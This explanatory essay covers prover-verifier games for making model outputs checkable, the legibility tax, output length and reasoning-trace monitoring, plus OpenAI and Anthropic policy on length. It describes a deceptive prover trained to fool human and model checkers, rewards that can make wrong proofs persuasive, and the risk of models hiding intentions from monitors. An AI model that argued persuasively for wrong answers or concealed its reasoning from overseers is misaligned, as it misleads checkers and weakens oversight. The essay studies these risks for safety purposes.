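Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each. The researchers compared the helpful prover's solutions from successive rounds with solutions from the starting model and from a model trained only for correct answers. Everyone saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers dropped four people whose judgments were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

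Training only for correct answers made people slower and less accurate at judging solutions, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. With the game, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

The improvement came with a loss of accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Whether it is acceptable depends on how people use the answers. A wrong answer does little harm if a checker catches it, but a model that fails on an extra fifth of its problems is hard to sell.

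The game also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. In a pilot study, ten people became worse at judging the deceptive prover's solutions as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the result. If the result holds up, a small verifier and a hurried person miss similar mistakes, so the verifier is a useful stand-in for the person, but a developer also has to keep users from getting access to the deceptive prover.

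The verifier's size matters too. Most of the experiments used verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that output a strong verifier model accepts will also be easy for people to read.

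### Separating solving from explaining

In the game, the same text has to solve the problem and persuade the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating these tasks, so that one model can reason in any form and another rewrites the result so a person can check it. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026.

A solver based on Llama-2-7B-chat was first trained only for correct answers. A translator was then trained to rewrite the solver's work for a small verifier while keeping the solver's final answer. A deceptive version of the translator sees the right answer and has to argue for a different one.

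The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, a difference of about one problem in the 1,024-problem test. A model that Kim and Lee trained with the ordinary game got 22.3%.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit. The translator starts from a worked solution, but the model in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of that model's low score. The fairest reading is that separating the two jobs kept the solver's accuracy, as you would expect when the translator has to copy the solver's answer.

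The translator copies the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and about 43% of its tidy proofs lead to a wrong answer. The reward may even encourage the translator to make wrong answers persuasive. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation receives minus its normalised verifier score if that score is above the average for its group of four, and −2 otherwise. Translations with normalised scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1 would therefore receive −1, −1, −2 and −2, so the more convincing ones get a higher reward. The next verifier also trains on these wrong answers, which should offset some of the effect.

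Kim and Lee showed that the translations preserve accuracy, but they didn't test them on people, so they haven't shown that the explanations are easier to check.

### Whether the checkable solutions were shorter

Neither method rewards brevity, yet the solutions that were easier to check seem to have been shorter. Kirchner and colleagues found that training only for correct answers made solutions longer, because the model solved each problem in several ways. People judged these longer solutions less accurately. The paper describes the helpful prover's solutions as coherent and well structured, but not as short. Kim and Lee found that translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they don't give average lengths.

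One of their examples shows why a shorter proof isn't always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The untrained translator's proof was about 200 words long and included steps such as identifying the problem statement. After eight rounds of training, the proof was about 100 words long. It gives yesterday's 42 books, works out today's 126 and then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition.

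Kim and Lee describe this proof as getting straight to the point, but it omits the step that a checker most needs. The deceptive translator's proof from the same round has the same two steps and ends with 126. The only difference that matters is the final number, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which proof is right. That is easy with 42 and 126, but the same omission in a tax return or a drug dose calculation would be harder to check.

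A weak checker can encourage padding. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. In a sample solution to a problem asking for the age of Shawna's father (45), the prover repeatedly writes that it will define "useful concepts" and then answers that he paid 385 dollars. Developers who train against a checker should therefore read samples as well as track scores, and should expect output length to depend on how good the checker is.

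### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI has had a published policy on length since its first Model Spec, which included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" (*Introducing the Model Spec*). By October 2025 the Spec also had the detailed examples about Paris and the piano tuners.

The Model Spec revision of 29 October 2026 drops most of the detailed style rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). In the 2025 version, the guidance on length was part of the guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the wider revision by saying that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Under that approach, a model would work out how much detail a reader wants instead of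 following a rule about it.

According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new Spec also has a section on human oversight, under which OpenAI's models should support correction and make their actions legible. This is closer to the goal of easy checking than a word limit would be. Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI labeling some of the deleted guidance, such as being curious and loving humanity, as "style". Treating length as style is open to a similar objection, because length affects whether people have time to oversee a model's work.

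OpenAI evidently still treats length as something to adjust, even though it has dropped most of its public style rules. On the day it dropped them, it also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering for people on the free and Go plans, according to Releasebot. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers didn't change. An update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May had also aimed for fewer overly long replies.

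Written rules still matter because OpenAI uses them in development. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a target that the company can train towards and evaluate against. In 2025 the company began collecting prompts to test how well its models follow each principle, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. If OpenAI removes a principle about length from the Spec, it may also drop the tests for it. Constantin notes that OpenAI concedes its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

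Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons, which it hopes will help Claude develop good values. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the company's January 2026 constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The constitution itself, *Claude's Constitution*, applies to Anthropic's general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. Anthropic's technical guidance leaves the choice of length to developers, who can specify it in the prompt.

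To tell whether any of these policies saves readers time, outsiders need separate figures for the length of answers and reasoning traces. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 generates fewer output tokens doesn't separate the two, because output tokens include hidden reasoning. A model could produce half as many tokens and still give users longer answers. A system card, a developer's report on a new model, could give the median length of final answers on a fixed set of everyday prompts and the share of necessary caveats those answers include.

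### The case for no explicit target

The best reason to set no target is that a missing caveat can cost far more than surplus text, partly because readers who can skim filler have no way to notice that a warning was left out. At the cost model's 50 cents a minute, cutting 300 words of filler from an answer saves about 63 cents. If one in 800 such cuts also removes a caveat that would have prevented a $500 mistake, the loss cancels the saving.

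Developers also have gentler options than a concision target. They can remove the length bias from their preference data, or let users request the length they want and change that request next time. A training target affects every user, including those who don't know it exists.

The result is different when the extra text consists of claims rather than filler. The 14-claim answer costs about $61 more to check than the short one, so cutting its ten unneeded claims is worthwhile unless this also removes a vital caveat in more than about one answer in eight. A careful method should remove vital caveats less often than that, so the argument against a concision target, though strong for filler, is weak for unnecessary claims.

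If raters favour longer answers, training will reward length even if the developer never set a target for it. Leaving length alone is reasonable once a developer has checked that padding earns no extra reward.

On balance, the evidence supports training models to give answers that people can check quickly and correctly, and preferring the shorter answer when two do equally well on that measure. It doesn't support a general reward for using fewer words.

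### A procedure for answers, traces and code

A developer should first measure how much longer the model's outputs are than minimal answers, and test whether the reward model prefers padding. If it does, the developer should repair the reward model before adding any new target. The table applies if excess length remains after the repair.

| Output | Target | Hold fixed | Measure | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
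| Final answer | Correct judgments by a checker with limited time | Accuracy, necessary caveats, honest confidence | Checking time, wrong answers accepted, omissions | Checkers accept more wrong answers, or further cuts save no time |
| Reasoning trace | None by default, or a loose limit if cost requires one | Accuracy, consistency, raw text for the monitor | Influences that the monitor detects, with and without the trace | Consistency or detection falls |
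| Code | Defects that a reviewer finds in limited time | Behaviour under the same tests, error handling, clear names | Review time, planted defects missed, changed lines | Reviewers miss more defects or need longer |

For final answers, the reward should never let brevity make up for a failure. One way is to give 1 point for a right answer that includes every necessary caveat and is accepted by the checker, minus up to 0.1 for the time the checker took. Even the slowest success then earns 0.9. An answer the checker rejects earns nothing, and neither does a right answer that lacks a necessary caveat. A wrong answer that the checker accepts loses a point, so the model gains nothing by being persuasive when it is wrong.

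This reward needs questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to get, and they tested it only on school mathematics. For reports and advice, a developer could use documents with planted errors, or have experts list what a good answer must contain, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did for military briefs. It is still unclear whether a model that learns to be checkable on these tasks stays checkable on others.

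Reasoning traces need different treatment because their main reader is a monitor. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on a model's reasoning could limit its performance and encourage it to hide its intentions. It is safer to let the model reason freely and have a separate step write the explanation for the user. The monitor should still get the original trace, since the explanation supports an answer the model has already chosen and may not show how the model reached it. If long traces cost too much, a loose length limit is a better start than rewarding the shortest trace.

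A smaller code change is better than a larger one only if both pass the same tests and reviewers understand them equally well. A developer can test reviewers' understanding by planting the same defects in a compact version and a fuller one, then giving each version to different reviewers. Some of the reviewers should be engineers who have never seen the original request, because someone like them may have to repair the code two years later.

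The stopping rules work only if the tests are large enough to detect a loss. Suppose checkers accept 20% of wrong answers before shortening, and the developer wants to notice a rise to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the developer needs about 1,100 judgments of wrong answers for each version. At 45 seconds a judgment, that takes about 14 hours per version, plus time to judge the right answers that must be included so that checkers can't reject everything. With only 100 judgments of wrong answers per version, the developer would usually miss the rise and might keep shortening.
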